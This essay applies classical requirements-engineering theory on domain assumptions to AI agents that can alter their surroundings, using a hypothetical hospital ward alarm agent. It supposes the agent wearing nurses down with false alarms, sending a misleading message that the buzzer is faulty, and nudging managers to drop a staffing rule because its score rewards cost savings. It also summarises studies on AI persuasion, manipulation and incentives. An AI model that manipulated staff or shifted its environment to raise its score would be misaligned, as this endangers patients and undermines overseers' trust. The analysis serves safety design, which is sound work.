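# Domain facts and requirements when an AI agent can change its environment

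## The machine, the world and the two kinds of statement

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that involves working out what software has to achieve before anyone builds it. One of its central ideas is that nobody can show that software is correct by examining only the software. A lift controller may send the signals its designers intended and still leave passengers stuck between floors, because the motor takes longer to stop than the designers believed. To argue that the lift will come when a passenger presses the button, the designers need a description of how the controller behaves and facts they can rely on about motors, shafts and sensors. Engineers call those facts domain assumptions.

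In the classical theory, domain assumptions hold whatever the software does. A lift controller, for example, cannot alter the shaft. An AI agent here means a program that uses an AI model to choose its actions and software tools to carry them out. Such an agent, by contrast, can often alter things its designers took as fixed, such as how people behave, how noisy a room is, or which rules an institution keeps. An argument that rests on such a fact can then fail even though the agent does everything its designers specified.

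The theory took shape in the 1990s, mostly in the work of Michael Jackson, an English software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including control. They published papers on the subject from 1992 to 2000.

### What the machine and the world share

The *machine* is the software-controlled system that a project sets out to build. The *world*, or environment, is the part of reality that the machine interacts with and where people will judge its effects. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says that the world of a lift controller includes the floors, the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The boundary between machine and world depends on the project. For someone writing the kernel of an operating system, the other programs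 on the same computer belong to the world because they already exist, while the kernel is still to be built.

The machine and the world can affect each other only through *shared phenomena*, which are events or states that belong to both. When the controller turns on the lift motor, this is a single event in both the controller and the motor switch, even if the programmer and the switch's manufacturer have different names for it. A bit in the controller's memory and a sensor at floor 2 share a state in the same way. Many other phenomena belong to only one side. The machine doesn't register when a passenger gets tired of waiting and walks off, and the position of the heads on its disk drive doesn't affect people in the lobby.

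Either the machine or the world controls each shared phenomenon. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) defines control of an event as the power to perform it spontaneously, so long as no other constraint rules it out. Its example is a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. Visitors control two of the shared events, inserting a coin and pushing the barrier, and the machine controls the other two, locking and unlocking. The machine cannot make anyone insert a coin. It can influence pushes by keeping the barrier locked to prevent them, but visitors still control that event, because without them no push would ever happen.

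Jackson and Zave also hold that two sides never jointly control an event. Where either side might start the same kind of event, Jackson and Zave split it into two kinds with separate names.

### Facts and wishes

The theory borrows its main distinction from grammar. Jackson's 1995 book, in a passage included in TU Eindhoven's *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, gives the examples "You sing", which is in the indicative mood and asserts a fact, and "May you sing!", which is in the optative mood and expresses a wish. In requirements engineering, an *indicative statement* describes what is true of the world without the machine having to make it so. An *optative statement* describes what people want to be true and rely on the machine to bring about.

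Jackson's lift shows both at work. The customer's wish is that when someone presses a button, the lift comes to that floor. Jackson then lists some facts about the equipment:

- If the machine switches the motor on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- The up-sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
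- If the machine switches the motor off while the car is rising, the car halts after a further 8 inches.

The machine has no direct access to the position of the car. It can set the polarity, switch the motor on, wait for the up-sensor at the right floor to come on, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches short of the floor. If the machine reacts at once, the car travels another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car needed 20 inches to stop, the same sequence of signals would carry it well past the floor.

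In Jackson's account, indicative and optative statements both describe the world with the machine installed and running, not the world before and after it arrives. They differ in what guarantees them. The wording of that guarantee varies slightly between sources, though the difference doesn't matter for a lift. Jackson writes of what is true irrespective of the machine's behaviour, whereas University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that draws on a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, describes the world as it would be "without or in spite of the machine".

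Jackson and Zave recommend keeping facts and wishes in separate descriptions and using each description's label, rather than its verbs, to indicate its mood. One reason is that the wishes become facts once the system works, and sentences whose verbs marked them as wishes would then need to be rewritten.

### Why W and S together must yield R

The argument uses three kinds of statement. The *requirement*, R, is an optative statement about the world that expresses what the customer wants. The *domain assumptions*, W, are the indicative statements the argument relies on. The *specification*, S, is an optative statement about the machine's behaviour at its interface with the world.

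According to Jackson and Zave, a specification must meet three conditions that a requirement need not. It must mention only shared phenomena, constrain only phenomena that the machine controls, and make the machine's actions depend only on what has already happened. At the zoo, the requirement that entries never exceed payments breaks the first condition, since the machine cannot detect a visitor entering. Jackson and Zave therefore look for facts that connect entering to something the machine can detect and prevent. A visitor has to push before entering, and nobody can push while the barrier is locked. Using these facts, they replace the requirement with a stricter one, that pushes never exceed coins, and from it they derive rules for locking and unlocking that a programmer can implement.

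The specification's timing also depends on the physical turnstile. Its hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows it, and at least 10 more before the next push. The machine therefore has 760 milliseconds after a push to lock the barrier behind a visitor who has used up the last coin, but this limit is valid only if the damping works as described.

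The *correctness argument* is the demonstration that R follows from W and S:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left by logic alone. W and S must be consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Authors use different letters for the domain assumptions. Jackson writes E, for environment. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine-learning systems, uses D, and *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which applies it to AI agents, uses K, for domain knowledge.

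Jackson insists that the relationship is an entailment and not an implication. Suppose an engineer asserted, "If W and S are true, then R is true." Unless that sentence were a truth of logic, it would be one more claim about the world, and it might be true only because of some fact that nobody had written down. A reviewer could not check that fact or even know it existed. With an entailment, R has to follow from the listed statements with no further knowledge of the world, so a missing fact shows up as a gap in the derivation. In his 1999 talk *Problem Analysis and Structure*, Jackson says that if the machine behaves as specified and the domain has the properties described, it is impossible for the requirement not to hold.

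Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift gives the machine no way to detect who pressed which button or who has just left, so the customer needs different equipment rather than better software.

Most real arguments also fall short of proof. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of teaching slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives the example of a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions at once. To conclude that crossing traffic will not collide, we must also assume that drivers obey the lights and that their cars work. With that assumption added, the slides call the derivation valid "sort of, in a hand-wavy way". The logic is sound enough, but the claim about drivers is weaker.

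### The patient monitor

The last paper in Zave's list is *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000), by Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave. Its running example is a monitor that has to notify a nurse if a patient's heart stops. The machine has a buzzer at the nurses' station and a sensor that picks up sounds from the patient's chest.

They sort phenomena by which side controls each one and whether the other side can detect it. This gives four groups, shown here for the monitor and Jackson's lift.

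| Controlled by | Detectable by the other side? | Patient monitor | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | No | The patient's heartbeat; the nurse | A passenger who gives up and leaves |
| World | Yes | Sounds from the patient's chest | The state of a floor sensor |
| Machine | Yes | The buzzer | Switching the motor on |
| Machine | No | The stored sensor data | The position of the disk heads |

The requirement concerns only the first row. Neither the heartbeat nor the nurse is within the machine's reach, and the specification can speak only of the two middle rows, chest sounds and the buzzer. The domain assumptions have to join them up at both ends:

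- W1: if the patient's heart stops, the sound from the chest falls below a certain threshold for a certain time.
- W2: there is always a nurse close enough to the buzzer to hear it.
- S: if the sound stays below that threshold for that time, the machine sounds the buzzer.
- R: if the patient's heart stops, a nurse receives a warning.

Suppose the heart stops. By W1, the chest goes quiet for long enough. By S, the buzzer sounds. By W2, a nurse hears it, and hearing it counts as being warned, so R holds.

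If W2 is removed, the remaining statements prove only that a buzzer sounds at the nurses' station, but the customer asked for a nurse to receive a warning. The sentence "if W1 and S hold, a nurse receives a warning" might still be true of a given hospital, because a nurse always sits there. Since Jackson insists on entailment, that fact has to be written down.

### The ward agent

If the monitor is replaced with an AI agent that manages the alarms for a whole hospital ward, the agent still sounds the buzzer, but it also sets the alarm thresholds, sends messages to staff and proposes rotas. Each of these is a machine-controlled phenomenon that people on the ward can detect. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) likewise treats an agent's call to a software tool as a shared phenomenon, equivalent to a click on a button. Proposing a rota is a separate event from adopting it, which a manager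 controls.

The hospital wants more from the agent than it wanted from the monitor. Its requirement is that in at least 90% of cardiac arrests a nurse responds in time, meaning within the limit that the hospital sets. The specification tells the agent to sound the buzzer whenever the chest sound stays below the threshold for the set period, and to keep each threshold within a range that the clinicians have approved. W1 carries over for thresholds in that range. W2 was enough for a warning, but a response needs more, and three assumptions take its place:

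- Physical: the ward is quiet enough for a nurse on duty to hear the buzzer.
- Human: a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time.
- Institutional: a staffing rule keeps a nurse on duty at all hours.

If all three held without exception, a nurse would respond in time to every arrest. The requirement is only 90%, so they can sometimes fail. Let *a* be the share of arrests in which the ward is too loud, *b* the share in which a nurse hears the buzzer but does not respond in time, and *c* the share in which no nurse is on duty. If W1 and S never fail, the response fails in at most *a* + *b* + *c* of all arrests, so the requirement is met as long as that sum is no more than 0.10. Because these are shares of arrests, not of hours, a ward that is quiet for most of the day would still not pass if it were too loud at the times when patients tend to collapse.

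None of the three is a law of nature. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold because of natural laws from *domain hypotheses*, which nobody expects to hold always, such as the hypothesis that drivers never use handbrakes below –50°. The quiet ward is a domain hypothesis. He also distinguishes *expectations*, which prescribe how people or other parts of the world should behave when the machine cannot enforce that behavior. He notes that expectations may need to be enforced in some other way, such as through a written procedure. The nurse's response is an expectation, and the staffing rule is a procedure of this kind. These distinctions matter little to the designers of a simple buzzer, because the buzzer has little power over any of the three.

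The ward agent has more ways to change its environment. If it sends staff more and more messages and each one sets off a chime, the ward can become too loud for anyone to hear the buzzer. If it sets thresholds so high that the buzzer keeps sounding for patients whose hearts are beating normally, nurses can stop responding to it. And if it keeps proposing rotas that seem to work with fewer people, the hospital's managers may decide that the staffing rule is wasteful and drop it.

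## When a fact that the machine can change still counts as given

The correctness argument for the ward includes "a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time" among its facts, yet the agent can make nurses stop responding. Whether the statement counts as a fact depends on what "indicative" means. The classical definitions classify statements about a lift shaft the same way, but they differ on statements about anything the machine can influence.

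### Where the definitions part

Jackson defines domain assumptions as true irrespective of the machine's behaviour. A few paragraphs later, he writes that a new system almost always changes its environment significantly, and that engineers need the facts that hold after the change. He adds that some of these changes are very hard to predict, and calls traffic patterns and human habits and skills notorious examples. If the engineers predict wrongly, their domain assumptions will be false.

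His definition and his advice conflict when applied to the nurses. Suppose they respond to nearly every alarm before the agent arrives, but learn to ignore most alarms after a few months with it. He advises engineers to describe the new habit. But the nurses formed it only because of how this agent behaved, and a quieter agent would have left them with a different habit. The fact that they ignore most alarms is therefore not true irrespective of the machine's behaviour, so his definition excludes it.

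We could reconcile the two by treating installation as a one-time disturbance. A city installs new traffic lights, drivers change their routes, and from then on the routes stay much the same whatever the lights do from minute to minute. Jackson may have had only this kind of change in mind. This reading doesn't cover an agent that keeps adjusting its thresholds and messages, because the nurses will keep changing their behavior in response.

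Zave and Jackson's wording on the University of Waterloo's course page, "without or in spite of the machine", is no easier to apply. Without the machine, nothing sounds the buzzer, so there is no response to describe. "In spite of" would require nurses to respond however badly the machine behaves. The same page defines an optative statement as one that describes the environment as we would like it to be because of the machine. If nurses keep responding because the agent keeps false alarms rare, their response comes close to fitting that definition.

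Jackson's 1999 paper *Problem Analysis Using Small Problem Frames* has the strictest wording. Jackson asks for the "unconditional" properties of the world, those that do not depend on the machine. A table of who controls each phenomenon will not show which facts the agent can change, so not everything under the world's control can be treated as given. This is because Jackson counts only proximate control. The lift mechanism controls the floor sensor because the arrival of the car closes it, and the computer's indirect power to send the car there does not count. By the same rule, a nurse controls her own response to an alarm, even if months of false alarms have taught her to stay in her chair.

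### Three readings of "indicative"

H(*m*) is the statement that, with machine *m* running on the ward, a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time. We can then ask which machines H must be true for in order to count as indicative.

- On the *unconditional* reading, a statement is indicative if it is true whatever any machine does. H(*m*) must hold for every *m* that someone could connect to the ward.
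- On the *specification* reading, it is indicative if it is true for every machine that meets S. H(*m*) must hold for each of those.
- On the *installed* reading, it is indicative if it is true once this particular machine is running. H(*m*) must hold for the one agent that the hospital uses.

A statement that passes the unconditional test also passes the specification test. If the hospital's agent meets S, a statement that passes the specification test also passes the installed test. The looser tests allow more facts to be used in the argument, but those facts support less.

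Under the unconditional reading, H fails, because a machine could sound the buzzer every minute, day and night, and nobody would keep running to the bedside. The engineers then have to remove H from W, and what remains proves only that a nurse hears a buzzer. Facts that pass this test are valuable because engineers can revise S without checking them again, but few facts pass if we take the test literally. For example, a lift controller that switched the motor on and off without pause might burn it out, and the car would then no longer start to rise within 0.2 seconds of switching on. Engineers can rely on Jackson's lift facts only because nobody intends to build such a controller.

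**The specification reading.** The result now depends on S, and for the ward's S the statement still fails. S allows the agent to sound the buzzer when no chest has gone quiet, so a machine that buzzes every minute can meet S. The engineers could forbid this, but thresholds near the top of the clinicians' approved range might still produce enough false alarms to wear the nurses down. H becomes available only when S is tight enough that every machine meeting it leaves the nurses willing to respond.

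Suppose the engineers tighten S that far. They can then argue that the machine meets S, that nurses keep responding because it does, and that R follows. This is not circular as long as they can show that the machine meets S without first assuming that nurses respond. Jackson requires this kind of independence when he says that engineers must be able to show a specification is satisfiable without appealing to properties of the environment. A specification that told the agent to "keep alarms at a level nurses respond to" would violate his condition, since whether the agent met it would depend on the nurses. (Some arguments that run in a loop are sound, but only under conditions on the order of events.)

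The step from "the machine meets S" to "nurses keep responding" is also a claim about the world. Jackson insists on entailment, so W must include that claim: *if the machine's behaviour satisfies S, a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time*. If this conditional is true at all, it is true on the unconditional reading, because it doesn't apply to machines that violate S, and H holds for all the others. So whenever a plain statement passes the specification test, a conditional version of it passes the strictest test.

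**The installed reading.** H may well be true of the agent the hospital already has, and the hospital can check by watching it. This supports an argument about a system in use but gives little help in building one. Jackson and Zave derive S from R with the help of W. If W describes the world with the finished agent running, the engineers can't establish W until they have the agent, but they need W to derive S and S to build the agent. They can escape this circle by predicting how the finished agent will behave. However, if the prediction goes beyond what S guarantees, the argument depends on facts about the machine that nobody has written down. Replacing the agent's AI model could then make H false, even if the new version meets S just as well.

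Taken literally, the installed reading also makes deriving R trivial. R says that a nurse responds in time in at least 90% of cardiac arrests, which is true once the system works. If being true while the machine runs were enough for a statement to belong in W, the engineers could put R in W and derive it from itself, without using S. Jackson blocks this by requiring that the environment, not the machine, guarantee each indicative property. The installed reading needs this extra requirement, but it is hard to say whether the environment or the machine guarantees H.

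### Treating the nurse's response as a prescription

Van Lamsweerde would class the nurse's response as an expectation, which he counts as a prescription rather than a fact. His example of an expectation is that the driver shall press the accelerator if he or she wants to start.

The label matters because engineers can negotiate, weaken or replace a prescription, but not a description. For example, a hospital can agree with its nurses on who answers first, train them, or write a procedure, but it cannot negotiate how sound fades along a corridor. Van Lamsweerde also warns that assumptions tend to be more volatile as the world around the system evolves, and deserve special scrutiny.

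Burkin (2023), in *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering*, notes the contrast with Zave and Jackson, who include such assumptions in descriptive domain knowledge. Burkin's version of the correctness argument follows van Lamsweerde and divides W in two:

SofReq, Asm, Dom ⊨ SysReq

The software requirement, the assumptions about people and devices (Asm), and the domain properties (Dom) together guarantee the system requirement. On the ward, the nurse's response would go under Asm, and the fact that a stopped heart makes no sound would go under Dom.

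This division draws attention to the right statements and gives each one an owner, but we still need a fact about nurses. "The nurse shall respond" does not imply that anyone reaches the patient. The derivation also needs the claim that nurses will do as the hospital prescribes, and we then have to ask for which machines that claim is true.

Van Lamsweerde's test for an expectation is that the machine cannot enforce it. This leaves a second gap, because a machine may be able to undermine something it cannot enforce. For example, the ward agent can easily teach a nurse not to respond, even though it has no way to make her respond. Burkin's example of a meeting scheduler shows a milder form of the same influence. If the designers can assume that participants reply promptly, the scheduler can just wait. If they cannot justify that assumption, they need a further requirement, such as automatic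 reminders. Once the scheduler sends reminders, promptness depends partly on the scheduler, and people who get too many may start deleting them unread.

Sorting facts by subject does not help decide which ones count as given either. Burkin says that domain properties, which hold whatever the system does, are often physical laws or organisational facts. The ward's staffing rule looks like an organisational fact, but the agent's rotas can lead managers to drop it.

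### Programs that become part of what they model

Meir Lehman described a similar problem in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980), more than a decade before Jackson and Zave's papers. He classified programs by their relationship to the environment in which they run. An S-program solves a completely specified problem, such as finding the lowest common multiple of two integers, and is correct if it meets the specification. A P-program, such as a program that plays chess, addresses an exactly stated problem but has to approximate the solution. An E-program mechanises a human or societal activity.

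Lehman wrote that an E-program becomes "a part of the world it models" (quoted in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of his paper of the same title). A complete model of that world would therefore have to include the program and the consequences of running it. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) lists what the program affects, including its users' habits, capabilities and expectations.

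Lehman concluded from this that an E-program should be judged by how it behaves in operation. Developers may prove that a program is correct and find it useless, or find that it violates its specification but still satisfies everyone who uses it. An agent that sounds the buzzer exactly as S requires would be correct but useless on a ward where nurses have stopped listening.

Lehman and Ramil argue in *Evolution in Software and Related Areas* (2001) that putting successive versions of a program into use inevitably changes the activity it supports and the domain in which it operates. Users see software deteriorate, often because assumptions built into it have stopped being true, so Lehman and Ramil describe maintenance as keeping those assumptions valid. In *The role and impact of assumptions in software development, maintenance and evolution* (2005), Lehman calls the gradual invalidation of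 assumptions an inevitable and probably dominant cause of software evolution.

The evidence for the part about users is indirect. Lehman and Ramil plot the size of OS/360, measured in modules, over successive releases. It grew along a nearly straight line until release 19 and became unstable after release 20, and they attribute the instability to excessive positive feedback. The plot is consistent with the idea that programs change the people who use them, but it doesn't test that idea because it includes no data on what users did.

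### Whether the separation survives

A defender of the classical theory can say that an influenced statement was never indicative. Jackson defines indicative properties as those that the environment itself guarantees. If the agent can stop nurses responding, the environment never guaranteed their response, and an engineer put the statement in the wrong description. Jackson allows for such mistakes in using the theory when he says that failed predictions produce false assertions about the environment. On this view, the engineer should move the statement rather than change the theory.

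This is right about the definition, but the statement does not fit any other category. Jackson recognises properties that the environment guarantees and properties that the machine is to guarantee. Neither side guarantees the nurses' response alone. The agent can destroy their willingness to respond but cannot secure it, since an exhausted nurse may fail to answer even a very rare alarm. The engineers cannot put the statement into the specification S either, because a specification may constrain only what the machine controls.

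The engineers need a replacement for the statement that a nurse who hears the buzzer responds in time, and a conditional can provide one. Suppose the nurse does respond in time as long as the machine sounds the buzzer only for quiet chests and keeps every threshold below some level *t*. That conditional can go into W, and the two restrictions can go into S, since the agent controls both the buzzer and the thresholds. The original statement then follows from W and S together. So the classical theory can stay as it is, provided that such a conditional exists and the engineers can find it.

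The conditional suggests a more modest defence, that the separation holds relative to a stated range of machine behaviour. Let B be a set of possible behaviours, where a behaviour is the whole history of what the machine does at its interface. W is indicative relative to B if the world keeps W true for every behaviour in B. The correctness argument then needs three things:

1. W is true throughout B.
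2. S permits only behaviours in B.
3. R follows from W and S.

The earlier readings differ only in the choice of B, which can contain everything a machine could do, everything S permits, or only what the installed agent does. Engineers already rely on such ranges without saying so. For example, the lift facts hold for controllers that don't abuse the motor. Even W1, the ward's most physical assumption, holds only if the thresholds are not too low, because a stopped heart would never register if the threshold were below the sensor's background noise. The lower end of the range that the clinicians approved therefore protects W1, and the upper end is supposed to keep the nurses from losing patience.

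This is the most workable meaning of "indicative" for the ward, but engineers have to define B by what the machine does. If they define it as "all behaviours under which nurses keep responding", H becomes true by definition, and nobody can check whether S stays inside B without already knowing how nurses will react. Engineers also have to consider long histories. A threshold that causes no trouble at first may have ruined the nurses' confidence by the end of the month, so a one-week trial is weak evidence of what will happen over a year.

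Combinations of behaviours also matter, because nurses who can cope with either high thresholds or a stream of messages may not cope with both. The 90% requirement holds for every behaviour in B if W1 never fails within B and the largest values that *a*, *b* and *c* reach anywhere in B add up to no more than 0.10. Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of arrests lost to noise, to nurses who don't respond and to an unstaffed ward. Widening B gives the agent more freedom, but it can raise those largest values and can never lower them.

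A sceptic may accept the logic but object that it leaves too few useful facts, because hardly any are independent of a capable agent. No agent can change the fact that stopped hearts are silent, that sound fades with distance, or that a nurse cannot be at two bedsides at once. But these facts don't ensure that a nurse will go to the patient when the buzzer sounds. The requirement concerns people and institutions, which an agent with access to messages and rotas can influence, and Jackson himself calls human habits notoriously hard to predict. Each new tool multiplies the combinations in B, while evidence about nurses accumulates only as fast as a hospital can observe them. Eventually W becomes a forecast of how the hospital will react to this agent, and nobody can separate facts about the world from facts about the machine.

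The sceptic is right about the unconditional reading, which leaves the ward with no usable argument. But a correctness argument needs only facts that hold for everything S permits, not facts that are independent of everything the agent could do. If the hospital can hold the agent to S, it can keep the set of permitted actions small even when the agent is very capable. Lehman's work also offers the sceptic doubtful support. Lehman and Ramil describe maintenance as keeping a set of assumptions valid, which makes sense only if developers can distinguish the assumptions from the program. Their account of ordinary software, released version by version, implies that engineers must keep revising W, not that W can never hold over any range.

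Greater capability does make the first condition on B harder to meet. If W fails for a few strange behaviours in B, it may not matter with a simple program that will never produce them, but an agent that searches for effective actions might produce them. Suppose S limits the number of messages per shift but not their wording. A single message telling staff that the buzzer is faulty this week would be within the limit, and it could stop more responses than a hundred false alarms. The engineers therefore have to make sure that W is true for every behaviour in B, so they must either restrict the wording or show that nurses would respond anyway.

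For some assumptions nobody may be able to do this, and the sceptic is right about those. The staffing rule could be one of them, because there is no obvious number of lean rotas at which managers would abandon it, and their decision will also depend on budgets and on who is in charge. If the engineers cannot state a range of proposals within which the rule will hold, they have no support for the claim that a nurse is always on duty, and the hospital should not say it has shown the agent to be correct. The hospital can still count the arrests that happen when no nurse is on duty, but the count covers only the rotas its managers have adopted so far.

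## Listing the assumptions and finding those the agent can change

The ward's correctness argument can use only domain assumptions that stay true under every behavior the specification S permits. To identify these, the engineers have to list each assumption separately and ask how the agent could affect it.

### Writing the list

Each entry should make a single claim that an observation could refute. "Conditions on the ward support a timely response" doesn't qualify because it combines noise, nurses' habits and staffing, and nobody could say what would refute it. The ward's three assumptions already separate these, but "quiet enough" still needs a test, such as sounding the buzzer at different hours and checking whether the nurse on duty heard it. A good model is Burkin's assumption that participants answer meeting requests within three days, which a single late reply refutes. The time limit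 that sets what the hospital means by "in time" doesn't belong on the list because it is a definition, and Burkin points out that definitions have no truth value.

Each entry also needs a named person who vouches for it. In Burkin's example of a train whose doors must stay closed while it moves, the engineers check their assumptions with the people who own the speed sensor and the door actuators. On the ward, the technician who maintains the alarms could vouch that the buzzer is audible, the head nurse could vouch for the nurses' response, and a hospital manager could vouch for the staffing rule. The engineers should ask each person what would make them withdraw the claim.

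This works less well when the person who vouches for an assumption also hears from the agent. For example, the manager who promises that the staffing rule will stay might drop it after reading the agent's rotas. The engineers then need other evidence, such as a count of the shifts when a nurse was actually on duty.

### Two questions and four classes

The engineers then ask two questions about each statement:

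1. Can any behaviour open to the agent change whether it is true?
2. Does the agent's objective or training reward behaviour that does so?

To answer the first question, they can trace how each of the agent's four means of acting (the buzzer, the thresholds, the messages and the rota proposals) might affect each of the three assumptions. That makes twelve pairs to check before they consider combinations. They have to trace effects through people as well as equipment.

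The answers put each statement into one of four classes:

- Beyond the agent's reach. Nothing the agent can do will make a stopped heart beat audibly, so the engineers can leave this fact in W as it stands.
- Breakable only by behaviour that S forbids. W1, the link between a stopped heart and a quiet chest, depends on the lower limit that S sets for thresholds, so it can stay as long as the hospital can hold the agent to S.
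- Changed by behaviour that S permits. The argument can't use such a statement as written, even if it is true today.
- Unknown. Nobody can say whether permitted behaviour would make the statement false. The engineers should not rely on it until they have evidence.

The second question affects how seriously to take behaviour that looks far-fetched, though it doesn't change which class a statement belongs to. An agent that isn't rewarded for wearing down the nurses may never find the worst way of doing so, but if its score rises when they stop responding, training is in effect a search for that behaviour.

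### What messages can do to people

The agent can reach the nurses and managers through text. The best current evidence on what AI systems can achieve through text concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen online workers did, by 5.6 more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and by 4.6 more than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent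 about eight hours researching them.

Behaviour matters more to the ward than opinion. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. This is limited comfort for a hospital, because those debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points, the best human result in the study. An agent that sends short messages slowly may persuade as well as a very good human advocate. It may not need to be accurate either, since participants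 mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

These findings may not fully apply to the ward, because the participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, the donation was small, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could detect no effect on a new donation. They did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and the ward agent can write to the same staff every shift. Fading may not protect the staffing rule either, because the agent only has to persuade a manager on the day of the decision.

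These experiments are relevant to what a manager might do after reading a well-argued rota, or a nurse after reading that the buzzer is faulty. They don't measure how hundreds of false alarms affect a nurse, because that effect comes from habit rather than argument.

They also show what AI systems can do when told to, not how often the systems would do it unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. "Efficacy" is whether manipulation changes what people believe and do, and "propensity" is how readily a model resorts to manipulative tactics. A model could score high on one and low on the other, so the engineers also need to find out what the agent's objective rewards.

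### What the agent's score rewards

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to look for such rewards using a *causal influence diagram*, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for what the agent is trying to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into the decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses, and any other arrow shows that one thing directly affects another.

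Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. The system can therefore gain by changing the user's opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict.

Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. To test for one on a variable X, we imagine that the agent's actual decision stands in every other respect, but that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. If U is the utility and U(X*d*) is the utility in this imagined case, there is an incentive when, given what the agent observes,

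E[U(X*d*)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, where E is the expected value. The agent's influence on X then makes a difference to its utility.

Engineers can look for such incentives without knowing any of the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path D → … → X → … → U. "Admits" means that some choice of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. Engineers who find no such path can therefore rule out the incentive, provided the diagram is right, but finding a path shows only that there may be one.

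To apply this to the ward, suppose the hospital scores the agent on the share of arrests at which it sounds the buzzer and on the money its rotas save. We can treat its policy for a whole month as a single decision, and draw these paths:

- agent's policy → buzzer sounds at an arrest → score
- agent's policy → chimes from messages → noise on the ward → timely response
- agent's policy → false alarms → nurses' willingness to respond → timely response
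- agent's policy → managers' support for the staffing rule → nurses on duty → wage bill → score

The number of nurses on duty also affects timely response, but no arrow leads from timely response to the score. Noise and willingness are therefore not on any path to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on either. The staffing rule is on a path to the score, and the incentive is in the wrong direction because the score goes up if managers drop the rule.

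The engineers have to work out that direction themselves. If the hospital scored the agent on timely responses alone, all three assumptions would lie on a path to the score, but the agent would gain by keeping them true. (Changing the score is one way to remove a control incentive by design.)

A missing path doesn't make an assumption safe. Everitt and colleagues state that their incentives leave out side effects. The ward agent might keep thresholds near the top of the approved range as a margin against missing an arrest, and wear the nurses down with false alarms without changing its score. So the engineers need to ask what the agent can do, even where nothing rewards it for doing so.

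The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They depend on someone having drawn the right arrows, and an engineer who never thought of the chimes would leave out the path through noise.

### From incentives to behaviour

An agent may have an incentive and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. The paper studies *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which a learner's own behaviour changes the data it receives. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away those who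 are hard to predict.

Their experiments used very small learners and are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful to study. In one test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earned a full point more in the next. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should always have defected. Ordinary learners almost always did.

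They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the researchers had changed only how they selected learners and not the rewards. A second test showed the same pattern. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, and a deliberately bad prediction of the second made the first easier to predict on the next step.

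Cooperation also occurred without a population to select from. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting move and an artificial memory. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in who used the service and what they liked. At equal accuracy, it produced more of this shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers called the simulation extremely crude. They had built the possibility of shift into it, so the result shows that selection can exploit an existing pathway, but not how common such pathways are.

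Something similar could happen on the ward without anyone intending it. A supplier might run several versions of the agent in different hospitals and keep the highest-scoring ones each quarter. Even if every version planned only for the current shift, the supplier would be selecting for whatever raises scores over a quarter, including changes to the staff.

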